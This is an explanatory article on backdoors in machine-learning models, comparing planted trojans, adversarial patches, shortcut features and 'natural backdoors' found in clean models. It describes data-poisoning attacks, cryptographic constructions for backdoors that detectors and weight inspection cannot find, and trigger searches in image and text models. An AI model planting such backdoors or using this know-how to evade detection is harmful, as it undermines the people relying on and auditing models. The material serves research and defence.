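# Natural backdoors and how they relate to trojans, shortcut features and adversarial examples

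## Trojans, shortcut features and adversarial examples

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden response in a machine-learning model to a particular pattern in the input, called the trigger. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but reliably gives a particular wrong output when the trigger is present. Most research concerns planted backdoors, where an attacker tampers with the training data, the training process or the finished model and keeps the trigger secret. But models that nobody has tampered with also respond to some patterns with reliable errors, and some researchers call these responses natural backdoors. Others avoid the term because it implies an attacker and because very similar failures already have other names, mainly "shortcut features" and "adversarial examples".

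This section uses one image classifier to illustrate trojans, shortcut features and adversarial examples. The classifier receives a photograph and returns one label from a fixed list of, say, a hundred animals and objects, with a confidence score. Its makers train it on 100,000 labelled photographs. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The makers then test the classifier on photographs they held back from training, find that it labels nearly all of them correctly, and put it to use. If nobody interfered at any point, it is a clean model. In each case, the example photograph shows a dog and the wrong label is "cow".

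### Planting a backdoor

Suppose that an attacker can reach the training photographs. The attacker picks 1,000 of them, 1 percent of the total, pastes a small red square into a corner of each and changes the label to "cow", whatever the photograph shows. The makers notice nothing and train as before. With F for the classifier, ℓ for the loss, y for the true label of a photograph x, and s for the red square, training now minimizes

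Σ ℓ(F(x), y) over the 99,000 clean photographs + Σ ℓ(F(x + s), "cow") over the 1,000 poisoned ones.

The classifier learns to recognize the hundred classes from the clean photographs. The easiest way for it to fit the poisoned ones as well is to learn that a red square in the corner means "cow". Hardly any clean photograph has such a square, so learning this rule does not interfere with recognizing the classes. When the attacker later stamps the square on the photograph of the dog, the classifier outputs "cow", which is the trigger's target class. An attacker can also make a trigger that works only on dogs, in which case dogs are its victim class.

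Researchers judge such an attack by two measures, which *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines in the usual way. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unmodified inputs, and the attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. The attacker wants both to be high, since a drop in clean accuracy might reveal the tampering. An attack doesn't need false labels, and in a "clean-label" attack the poisoned images keep their true labels.

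The attack goes back to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, who had outsourcing in mind: a customer who pays another company to train a network gets back a set of weights and can do little more than check their accuracy. They began with handwritten digits and used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at most 0.09 percent of the triggered digits escaped the false label. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10 percent of the training data. (Later attackers used less. The poisoning attack that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, ran for comparison with their own touched 1 percent.)

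Gu and his co-authors then tested the attack on American street signs, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The tampered network classified more than 90 percent of the stop signs that carried a trigger as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. In a version of the attack designed to produce any wrong label, a yellow square reduced the tampered network's accuracy to 1.3 percent. The same square lowered an untampered network's accuracy from 90 to 82 percent, so most of the effect came from the tampering, but the square also caused some errors without it.

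### Adversarial examples and universal patches

Making an adversarial example requires no access to training. The attacker takes the trained, clean classifier and the photograph of the dog, and computes how the score for "cow" would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. The attacker then shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats the step until the classifier outputs "cow". Formally, the attacker searches for the image x′ that maximizes log P("cow" | x′), with no pixel differing from the original by more than a small bound ε. The photograph looks unchanged to a person. The change is tailored to that one photograph, so the attacker has to compute a new one for the next dog.

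Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one change that would serve for nearly all photographs. Writing k(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x, they wanted a perturbation v such that

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − δ,

that is, a small v that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of natural images. Their procedure starts from v = 0 and goes through a sample of images. Whenever v fails to change the label of one, the procedure adds the smallest further push that takes this image over the boundary into another class, and then shrinks v back to the permitted size if it has grown too large. After a few passes v works on most of the sample.

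On six standard networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, such perturbations also changed the labels of 78 to 94 percent of 50,000 images outside the sample. They changed no pixel value by more than 10, on images whose largest values average about 250. A perturbation computed for one of the networks changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five. Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors did not aim at any target class, but in the network they examined, most of the altered images received one of a few "dominant" labels.

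A year later Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on invisibility and chose the target class themselves. They optimized a round sticker p to maximize

E[log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))],

where A pastes the sticker into an image x at location l after a rotation or change of scale t, and the average runs over random images, locations and transformations. The sticker therefore cannot rely on any particular background. In their demonstration a network saw a banana on a table and reported "banana" with 97 percent confidence. With the printed sticker beside the banana it reported "toaster" with 99 percent. They also pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster, which did much worse, so the sticker is more than a second object competing for the label. Their explanation is that the network must settle on one label per photograph, and that the sticker is far more salient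 to it than any real object.

A red square and an optimized "cow" sticker do the same harm to anyone who relies on the classifier. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call backdoors weaker versions of universal perturbations, because a backdoor attacker has to change both the model and the input, while a patch only requires changing the input. However, the backdoor attacker can choose the trigger, which can be much smaller than a patch. They planted a single-pixel trigger in an ImageNet model by corrupting the code that computes the loss, without changing the stored training data.

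Defenders use the same kind of search in trigger inversion, which Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Neural Cleanse*. For each class, an optimizer searches for the smallest patch that makes the model classify images from all other classes as that class. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor targeting that class.

### Shortcut features

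A shortcut feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. It can arise without an attacker. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, for example, so a classifier can score well on "cow" by detecting grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) gives the standard illustration. A commercial image-tagging service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a score of 0.99, but for a cow on a beach its top labels included "water" and "beach" and not "cow".

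Three photographs are weak evidence, but that paper's main experiment used images from wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place. The classifier got 19 percent of images wrong at locations it had seen in training and 41 percent wrong at new ones, with the same species in the same region. When the researchers cropped the images to the animals, the error rates fell to 8 and 20 percent, but the rate was still more than twice as high at new locations. Scenery therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Lighting and camera type also vary from place to place, and cropped images retain traces of them.

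*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) brought many such cases under one definition. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on test data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically. In a toy example, a network had to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use location instead of shape, so it could only guess once the researchers moved the objects. In a real case, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did surprisingly badly at new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions partly on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

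An ordinary accuracy test misses shortcuts and planted backdoors for opposite reasons. Grass is common in the held-out photographs, but it nearly always appears with a cow, so the shortcut gives the right answer. The photographs contain no red squares, so the backdoor is never triggered.

### What the three have in common

Trojans, shortcut features and adversarial examples all involve a change to a photograph that alters the model's output but not the photograph's true class. For example, a model can misclassify a dog because the photograph contains a red square, or a cow because it is on a beach. The three usually differ in who causes the failure, when, and how many inputs it affects.

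| | Planted backdoor | Adversarial example | Shortcut feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes in the photograph | A red square appears in the corner | Pixels shift slightly, or a patch appears | The background is unusual for the class |
| Who brings it about | An attacker who tampers with the model or its data | An attacker who alters only the input | Nobody |
| When | Usually during training | After training | During training |
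| Inputs affected | Nearly all, or most of a victim class | One, or most inputs for a universal perturbation or patch | Depends on how closely the cue went with the label |

The last row separates the three least well. Wang and colleagues distinguished backdoors from adversarial attacks partly by arguing that an adversarial change works on only one image, but universal perturbations and patches work on many. Planted triggers can also be narrow. TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence agencies on detecting trojans, built models whose triggers worked only on one class, or only at one position in the image. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes trojans and adversarial examples as "behaviorally" very similar. TrojAI's evaluators tried to make their models robust to adversarial examples so that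 detectors would not confuse the two, but confusion remained a problem.

### Two meanings of "natural backdoor"

Some researchers use "natural backdoor" for a response to a trigger in a model trained normally on untampered data. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) call this an "inherent backdoor" in *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. They found such responses in all 54 downloaded models they examined. In *Securing Code Understanding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to models that read program code. A natural trigger for such a model might be a variable name that happened to appear with one label in the training data.

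Chen and her co-authors distinguish natural backdoors from universal perturbations by origin. The model learns a natural trigger from its data, while an attacker's optimizer produces a perturbation. This distinction is harder to apply than to state, because they find natural triggers by trigger inversion, which is also an optimization method. They regard the results as probes that reveal cues already in the model, but a successful search cannot by itself show whether a pattern reveals a cue from the data or exploits some other sensitivity of the network.

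In its other sense, a "natural backdoor" is one that an attacker plants, using an object already in the photographs as the trigger. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, observed that many photographs in public image collections show one object beside others, such as a pencil on a table. An attacker who relabels the tables with pencils as "chair" and trains a model on the resulting dataset gets a backdoor triggered by the pencil, without editing any image. The researchers also wrote a tool that counts which objects appear together and picks out suitable triggers. An earlier paper, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), tested seven everyday objects as triggers. Only the object's presence in the photographs is natural, since the attacker chooses the trigger and supplies the false labels, so these backdoors don't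 bear on whether backdoors can arise by themselves.

Natural backdoors in Tao and Chen's sense raise the question of whether a backdoor has to be injected, and researchers disagree about the answer. Wang and colleagues write that a backdoor "must be injected into the model". Gu and colleagues contrast the backdoor that their own attack introduces with adversarial inputs, which they describe as "bugs in non-malicious models". Tao and colleagues define a backdoor without reference to the model's history. Under their definition, a model has a backdoor if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and a single transformation makes it assign most inputs of a victim class to a target class, without changing how a person would classify them. Reese and colleagues use "natural trojans" in their summary but prefer "natural vulnerabilities" in a later chapter, because "trojan" implies intent.

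The definition of a backdoor affects how a detector's results are judged. Suppose trigger inversion finds a tiny patch that makes the clean classifier label almost every image "cow", and the detector reports a backdoor. If a backdoor requires an attacker, the report is a false positive. On Tao's definition the report is correct, and the developers have a backdoor to repair. The two sides can agree on every fact about the classifier and its training and still disagree about whether a backdoor requires an attacker.

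## The view that a backdoor needs an attacker

The argument for requiring an attacker starts from what people use the word "backdoor" for. Someone who finds a backdoor in a building or a cipher wants to know who put it there and whether that person can still get in. An ordinary fault, however serious, does not raise these questions. On this view, whether a model has a backdoor depends on its history, so two models can behave identically even though only one has a backdoor.

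NIST, the American standards agency, adopts this view in its terminology for attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines a trojan as "a malicious modification to a model" and a backdoor pattern as a change to an input that triggers "adversary-specified" behaviour in a poisoned model. By these definitions, a model that nobody has attacked cannot contain a backdoor, whatever patches it responds to.

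### Sorting attacks by what the attacker controls

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models, such as the classifier of dogs and cows, by stage (training or deployment), the attacker's goal, what the attacker controls, and how much the attacker knows about the system. A planted red square and an optimized sticker differ in stage and in what the attacker controls, but they share a goal. Both are what Vassilev and colleagues call integrity violations, in which the model gives the answer that the attacker wants.

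Their list of capabilities has six entries. An attacker may control part of the training data, the model's weights, the inputs it later receives or the source code, or may only be able to send it queries. The remaining entry, "label limit", is really a restriction, for attackers who can alter training photographs but not their labels. Applied to the attacks described so far, the scheme gives roughly this:

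| Attack | What the attacker controls | What a defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by data poisoning | Some training photographs and their labels, and later inputs | Check where the data came from, and filter out suspicious samples |
| Clean-label backdoor | Some training photographs but not their labels, and later inputs | The same, though checking labels does not help |
| Model poisoning | The weights | Distrust the supplier, and inspect the model before use |
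| Code poisoning | The training code, including its random number generator | Review the code |
| Evasion with a universal patch | Later inputs only | Train on adversarial examples with correct labels, or average the answers over noisy copies of the input |

The last column is the main argument for the scheme, and Vassilev and colleagues give real cases that support it. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay through their conversations with it, and Microsoft took it down in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that identifies malware, someone submitted many near-copies of one kind of ransomware until the system misclassified it. All three systems kept learning from data that strangers sent them, so the way to stop these attacks was to restrict access to the stream of updates.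 By contrast, attackers who tried to get phishing pages past a commercial detector cropped, masked or blurred the images. They did not interfere with the training, so cleaning the training data would not have stopped them.

A defender can miss a backdoor by guarding against the wrong kind of access. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that people who train their own models on data they trust have no reason to run the usual backdoor defences, which assume untrusted data or an untrusted trainer. Their attack works through the code that computes the loss, and the defence they propose is specific to that route. An expert signs a record of the computations that training should perform, and the user compares every training step with it. This check would expose the attack's extra computations, but it would miss a trigger that the model learned by itself, because learning one adds no computations.

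An attacker can use some backdoors without controlling the testing data, although Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones that require control of both training and testing data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted a backdoor that makes a model rate any film review containing a certain name as positive. Reviewers may write that name without any prompting, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the input. Under NIST's definitions, this is a backdoor because somebody put it there, so access alone does not define a backdoor.

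### Where a trigger with no author belongs

Suppose one particular sticker makes the clean classifier label nearly every photograph a "cow". If a stranger finds the sticker by optimization and uses it, Vassilev and colleagues would class the attack as evasion at deployment, where they also put universal perturbations. If nobody uses the sticker and the model only mislabels a dog standing in a pasture, their scheme doesn't cover the failure, because it excludes flaws that cause failures "outside the context of adversarial use, such as inaccuracy". The scheme therefore classifies attacks that use a natural trigger but has no category for the trigger itself.

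Defining a backdoor by its attacker is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but less helpful to someone who has a finished model and no record of how it was made. Suppose a faulty scanner, rather than an attacker, left a red square on 1,000 photographs, and a clerical error gave them all the label "cow". With the same settings and random numbers, training would produce exactly the same weights as the deliberate poisoning did. By NIST's definitions this model has no backdoor, yet its makers would have to remove the same 1,000 photographs. Advice about whom to distrust therefore applies only if there was an attacker, but advice about which access to close can apply either way.

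### Locking a backdoor with a digital signature

The best technical support for the attacker-based view comes from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called "Snoogle" to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but Snoogle can tell paying customers how to change a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier always approves the loan.

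In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a classifier h̃ and also returns a secret key bk. The other takes any input x and the key, and returns an input x′ such that

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where the two classes are +1 and −1 and γ is a small bound. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows only polynomially) can tell h̃ from an honestly trained classifier with more than a negligible advantage over guessing.

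*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a crude version, a classifier that looks for a password in the lowest-order bits of the input and, if it finds one, returns whatever answer the neighbouring bits specify. Anyone who reads the classifier's code could find and use the password. Goldwasser and colleagues replace the password with a digital signature. The owner of a signature scheme signs messages with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature belongs to a particular message. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key.

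Snoogle builds the backdoor in four steps:

1. It trains an ordinary classifier h and generates a secret signing key sk and a public checking key vk.
2. It treats every input as three parts, x = (w, y, σ), where w is the bulk of the data, y is a single bit, and σ is n bits long, enough for a signature.
3. It adds the public key and a checking routine to the classifier. If σ is a valid signature of (w, y), the new classifier h̃ outputs (−1)^y. Otherwise it outputs h(x), as before.
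4. For a paying customer, Snoogle sets y to the desired answer, signs (w, y) with the secret key and writes the signature into σ.

The change affects at most n + 1 bits. In the photograph of the dog, an attacker could hide the signature in the lowest-order bits of the pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. A 512-bit signature with its extra bit would change at most 513 of them, each by one level of brightness.

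The bank's own inputs will practically never contain a valid signature, so h̃ and h agree on all of them. Even someone who reads the code cannot feasibly find an input on which the two differ. Seeing many doctored applications does not help them find a new one, because each signature fits only its own message. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. These results require only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, which is a basic assumption of modern cryptography. Further training does not necessarily remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone can rewrite a neural network, by adding one layer and modestly increasing its size, so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

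The weakness is that the signature-checking routine is visible in the network. A bank won't notice it if it can only send queries, but may become suspicious if it inspects the network and finds that a loan classifier verifies signatures.

### Hiding the key in the random numbers

Their other main construction withstands inspection of the weights as well. It applies to a simple kind of network, called random Fourier features, which computes

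h(x) = sgn( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ).

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution, leaves them fixed, and learns only the weights wᵢ. Snoogle trains the same way on the same data, but draws the gᵢ from a distribution with a secret regularity. For a certain short vector bk, the inner product ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding bk to an input therefore shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term in the sum changes sign, and the decision flips.

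Telling the doctored numbers from untampered ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If no efficient algorithm solves these problems, the bank can examine all the weights, the training data and the random numbers and find nothing wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for networks with one layer of ReLUs, the most common simple unit in neural networks. It relies on a different assumption about which problems are hard to solve.

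Vassilev and colleagues call these trojans "information-theoretically undetectable", which overstates the result. The proof covers only detectors with limited computing time, so it does not rule out detection by one with unlimited time.

Tampering with random numbers has a precedent in cryptography, where researchers discovered a backdoor in Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator that NIST had standardized. To prevent such tampering, the bank could supply the random numbers itself or have several servers generate them jointly, as long as at least one server is honest. The bank would also need proof that Snoogle ran the agreed algorithm. Such proofs still take a lot of computation, and they don't help a customer who relies on the supplier's expertise to choose the algorithm.

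This construction lacks non-replicability. The doctored input is x + bk, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key. Kalavasis and colleagues later combined both properties, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their networks by scrambling the code to conceal how it works. Their construction is theoretical, and they leave practical versions to others.

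### Four differences from natural adversarial examples

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that their backdoors are "qualitatively different" from adversarial examples that arise by themselves, and give four reasons. The reasons hold to different degrees for their two constructions, and some do not hold for an ordinary trojan such as the red square.

Even if an ideal training method produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, Snoogle could still deliver a classifier in which every input has one, and no efficient test could distinguish it from the ideal kind. With the signature construction, this holds only for tests that query the classifier. With the random-number construction, it also holds for tests that inspect the model. Planting a red-square trigger can also add a weakness that a model would not otherwise have, but a defender can often find it by searching for small patches.

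They also argue that anyone can look for a natural adversarial example and use it, whereas making a backdoored input requires a secret key. This is strictly true of the signature construction, but it is true of the doctored random numbers only until one pair of inputs leaks. An ordinary trojan such as the red square has no key in this sense, since anyone who sees the stamped dog can copy the square. Even someone who hasn't seen the square can often recover it by trigger inversion.

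They also point out that a backdoor can survive a check that the supplier trained the model as agreed. The doctored random numbers would pass this check, but the signature routine would not, because the agreed algorithm would never have added it. Whether the red square would pass depends on who supplied the photographs. If the customer's own data was already poisoned, the model will learn the backdoor even when it is trained as agreed. Natural triggers also pass, because they arise from training as agreed. The planted backdoor differs in that the customer can prevent it by securing the data and the random numbers, which would leave a natural trigger in place.

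The remaining difference is the size of the change needed. For an input of d numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues need a change of only about d^ε, for some small ε > 0, compared with about √d for natural adversarial examples. For the image with d = 150,528, √d is about 388, while d^ε is about 3.3 if ε = 0.1 and about 36 if ε = 0.3.

This comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the √d is an upper limit. It comes from a theorem in high-dimensional geometry that a random input very probably lies within a distance of order √d from the boundary between two classes. The nearest natural adversarial example may be much closer. For example, the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues change each number by at most about 4 percent of its usual maximum. If that maximum counts as 1, the whole change has Euclidean length at most about 16 for an image of this size. Goldwasser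 and colleagues themselves mention adversarial inputs that differ from the original in a single number, though by an enormous amount.

The d^ε guarantee is also limited because it describes what happens as d grows and doesn't establish much about a particular image size. If the key altered only three of the 150,528 numbers, a determined defender with large computers could still search all of the roughly 570 trillion possible sets of three positions. A practical attacker would want a longer key and would lose part of the advantage in size.

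A poisoned patch has no general size advantage of this kind, since it can be anything from a single pixel to a Post-it.

The size of the change to an input matters because one defence works against small changes even if the defender doesn't know who caused the weakness. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input removes the effect of any change much smaller than the noise, whether it exploits a planted backdoor or a natural weakness. However, more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can prepare a larger change.

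The cryptographic result supports the attacker-based view most strongly by limiting what a defender can learn from the model. An efficient search that found small universal perturbations in Snoogle's doctored networks but not in honestly trained ones would be a detector, which the proof rules out. The bank therefore cannot tell whether its network has a backdoor by studying the network, and has to know where the random numbers came from. However, the proof covers simple networks whose first layer stays fixed at its random starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive if training also adjusted that layer, as it does in most networks that people use. No proof rules out finding a trigger such as a red square or a Post-it, so for those backdoors the case for the attacker-based definition has to rest on its practical uses.

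### "Natural trojan" or "natural vulnerability"

TrojAI's evaluators tested detectors on models that they had labelled clean or poisoned. They took up the question of wording because they worried that clean models with triggers that nobody had planted would distort the programme's scores.

They first used the term "natural trojans", which still appears in some of their charts. They switched to "natural vulnerabilities" to avoid implying intent, since a spurious feature or other brittleness is not evidence that an adversary has used it for an attack. After experiments with patches on both kinds of model, they kept their original labels.

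A weakness in a model is a trojan only if someone put it there on purpose while the model was being made. In one of their examples, a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of site may learn to treat a soccer field as a sign of a school, because few military bases in its training data had one. It will then mistake a base with a soccer field for a school. An army that knows this could build a soccer field to hide a base. The army acts with intent, but nobody has tampered with the model, so by NIST's definitions this is an evasion attack and the model has no trojan.

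The evaluators' term, "natural vulnerability", avoids accusing anyone, but it is broad. When they applied it to shortcuts, they counted any change in the input's features that makes the model choose a wrong label, even if the wrong label varies. A developer told only that a classifier has a natural vulnerability can't tell whether it does slightly worse on photographs taken at eight in the morning or whether one sticker makes it label almost everything "cow".

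## The view that any reliable hidden trigger is a backdoor

Intruders can use a software flaw whether it was a mistake or deliberate, so software testers look for both kinds. Tao and colleagues want testers of machine-learning models to do the same. They define a backdoor by how a model responds to a trigger, whatever the reason for the response. By their definition, a faulty scanner that stamps red squares on mislabelled photographs creates a backdoor just as an attacker does. Ordinary training on clean photographs also creates one if the resulting model reliably responds to some trigger.

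Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) first presented this view in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, where they called these backdoors "natural". The version published in 2024 calls them "inherent" but keeps the definition. Both versions assume an attacker who has a copy of a finished, clean model and a few sample inputs but cannot alter the training. The attacker may want a universal trigger, which makes the model classify inputs of every class as the target class, or a label-specific trigger, which does this only for inputs of a victim class.

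### Four conditions

Let F be the classifier, ℓ the loss, x an input with true label y, v the victim class and t the target class. The trigger is a function g that turns one input into another, for example by stamping a square on it. H stands for an idealized person who labels inputs. A model has a backdoor if someone can find a g that meets four conditions:

1. Functionality: the model is accurate on ordinary inputs, so that E[ℓ(F(x), y)] ≤ η.
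2. Exploitability: the trigger makes the model output the target class.
3. Uniformity: the same trigger works on most inputs of the victim class. One formula covers this and exploitability, E[ℓ(F(g(x)), t)] ≤ τ, where the average runs over inputs of class v, or over all inputs for a universal trigger.
4. Stable human judgement: the trigger does not change how a person classifies the input, so that E[ℓ(H(g(x)), H(x))] ≤ γ.

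The functionality condition rules out a broken classifier that labels everything "cow". Uniformity is meant to rule out adversarial examples tailored to a single photograph. Without the condition on human judgement, an attacker could "trigger" the classifier by replacing the dog with a cow. A person may notice the trigger, as long as the dog still looks like a dog. Research on adversarial examples is traditionally stricter, requiring that people not notice the change at all.

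Tao and his co-authors call the thresholds η, τ and γ "small" but don't give them values. This matters most for τ, which sets how reliable a trigger has to be. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, each input contributes −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the target class. If the model chooses another class, p is at most one half, so the input contributes at least log 2, or about 0.69. A trigger that works on 94 percent of inputs therefore has an average loss of at least 0.04, and one that works on 58 percent has an average loss of at least 0.29. Counting the weaker trigger as a backdoor requires a τ of at least 0.29, which is hard to call small. Tao and his co-authors report attack success rates in their experiments instead of losses.

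### A distance in place of the human judge

Nobody can write down the function H, so Tao and his co-authors also give a practical definition. It keeps the conditions on the model and replaces the condition on the person with a limit on the size of the change:

D(r(g(x)), r(x)) ≤ β.

Here r maps an input into a "regulation space", D measures distance in that space, and β is the limit. For a sticker, the space is the image itself, and the distance is the number of changed pixels. This measure would be useless for a colour filter, which changes every pixel but leaves a dog recognizable. For a filter, r reduces the image to a few statistics of its style, such as the mean and spread of its pixel values, and D compares those.

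Tao and colleagues used this scheme to sort eleven planted attacks on image classifiers into four classes. Class I limits the number of changed pixels, Class II the Euclidean length of the whole change, Class III the largest change to any one pixel, and Class IV the change in features, such as style, that an encoder network extracts from the image. The scheme also has three classes for text, which depend on whether the trigger alters characters, words or sentence structure. They contrast it with surveys that sort attacks by what the adversary can do. The scheme can also describe a trigger that nobody planted, because it relies on how the trigger changes an input rather than on an adversary's access to training.

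The values of β, the limit on trigger size, come from the planted attacks, so a natural trigger counts only if it is no larger than the planted trigger it imitates. The limit is 6 percent of the pixels for patches on small images and 50 percent for "composite" triggers, which combine two pictures.

This is a fair way to compare natural triggers with planted ones, but it is a poor guide to human judgement. Earlier attackers chose the sizes of their triggers for their own reasons, and a small distance doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same, since changing a few pixels can turn a handwritten 1 into a 7.

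### How the search works

Finding a natural backdoor means finding g. For most pixel changes they write the trigger as

g(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The pattern δ is an image, and the mask m gives the share of each original pixel that the pattern replaces, from 0 to 1. For the red square, m is 1 in the corner and 0 elsewhere, and δ is red. To blend a faint cartoon into the whole photograph, m is a constant of at most 0.2. In a composite trigger, m is 1 over half the image and 0 over the rest, so the search only has to decide what to put in that half. Some planted triggers change their place and pattern from photograph to photograph. To imitate them, m and δ become the outputs of small networks that take x as input.

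Style changes need a different form, g(x) = Decoder(C(Encoder(x))). An existing encoder turns the photograph into features, a single adjustable layer C alters them, and a decoder turns the result back into a photograph.

An optimizer then adjusts the parameters θ of the trigger, while the model stays as it is, to minimize

E[ℓ(F(g(x)), t) + λR], with R = k · [D(r(g(x)), r(x)) / β]^b and b > 1.

The first term, the exploitation loss, falls as the model becomes more confident in the target class. The second, the regulation loss, penalizes large changes to the image. If b were 4, for instance, the penalty would be k/16 for a change of half the permitted size, k for a change at the limit, and 16k for a change of twice the limit. The optimizer can therefore alter the image almost freely well inside the limit, but the penalty rises steeply beyond it.

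This is trigger inversion with a wider choice of triggers. Tao and colleagues first tried the search on models with planted backdoors. Most of the recovered triggers resembled the planted ones. The triggers recovered for the composite attack and the faint noise of the "invisible" attack did not look much like the originals, but they still had very high success rates.

Text needs a different formula, because an attacker can insert words into a sentence without overwriting others. It also needs a different search method, because an optimizer cannot change a word by small amounts. Existing tools instead start with weighted mixtures of all the words in the vocabulary and push the weights towards single words.

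### What they found in 54 models

Tao and colleagues searched 54 downloaded, normally trained models for natural backdoors and found 315, with at least one in every model. Twenty of the models classify ImageNet photographs, twenty classify small CIFAR-10 images into ten classes, and fourteen classify text. The team drew the forty image models at random from larger collections.

Their most striking example is a patch for VGG16, a standard ImageNet network that they took from PyTorch's official site. The patch covers 0.9 percent of the image, about 22 × 22 pixels out of 224 × 224, and makes the clean network assign 93.82 percent of the 50,000 validation photographs to one class. They compare it with a patch covering 4.6 percent of the image that was planted in another ImageNet model, and conclude that the natural backdoor is easier to exploit. That holds for this pair but not in general, since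 an attacker who plants a trigger can choose its size, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used a single pixel.

More elaborate triggers also worked on clean ImageNet networks. A patch whose pattern and position changed with each photograph made one network classify every cat as a bird. Tao and colleagues found colour filters that barely changed how a photograph looked but caused up to 98 percent of images in a victim class to be classified as the target class.

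The table gives average success rates on the twenty CIFAR-10 models. Each model's rate is the highest among the several target classes or pairs of classes tested. A trigger that made the model output a random class would succeed 10 percent of the time.

| What is limited | Planted attack | What the trigger does | Success on all classes | Success on one victim class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels (Class I) | Patch | Adds a fixed patch | 88.31% | 94.52% |
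| | Dynamic | Adds a patch that varies in place and pattern | 83.58% | 89.22% |
| | Input-aware | Changes a few pixels, chosen for each image | 57.73% | 46.99% |
| | Composite | Replaces half of the image | 99.95% | 99.96% |
| Length of the whole change (Class II) | WaNet | Warps the image slightly | 31.50% | 44.50% |
| | Invisible | Adds faint noise that encodes a string | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| Largest change to a pixel (Class III) | Blend | Mixes in a faint picture or pattern | 86.39% | 94.67% |
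| | Reflection | Adds a reflection, as if from glass | 79.72% | 83.92% |
| | SIG | Adds faint stripes | 68.65% | 73.45% |
| Change in features (Class IV) | Filter | Applies a photo filter | 67.99% | 68.31% |
| | DFST | Gives the image a sunrise style | 89.78% | 96.64% |

They conclude from WaNet's low figures that natural backdoors of this type do not exist "in the wild", and suggest that this is because such warps do not happen in the real world. This explanation is incomplete at best, because some of the patches that work are random-looking pixel patterns, which real photographs don't contain either. The table also shows that the results depend heavily on τ. They call the results for input-aware triggers "reasonable", although these triggers fail on two images in five, and on more than half when there is a single victim class.

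In one clean sentiment model, adding the word "tomatoes" flips the classification of about 90 percent of the film reviews. All fourteen text models had triggers of at most ten words with success rates above 80 percent. For models that sort news stories into four topics, triggers of two to six words succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. The preprint adds two models that analyse compiled programs, where inserting five instructions had a success rate above 80 percent. *PELICAN* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) followed up with a study of such models.

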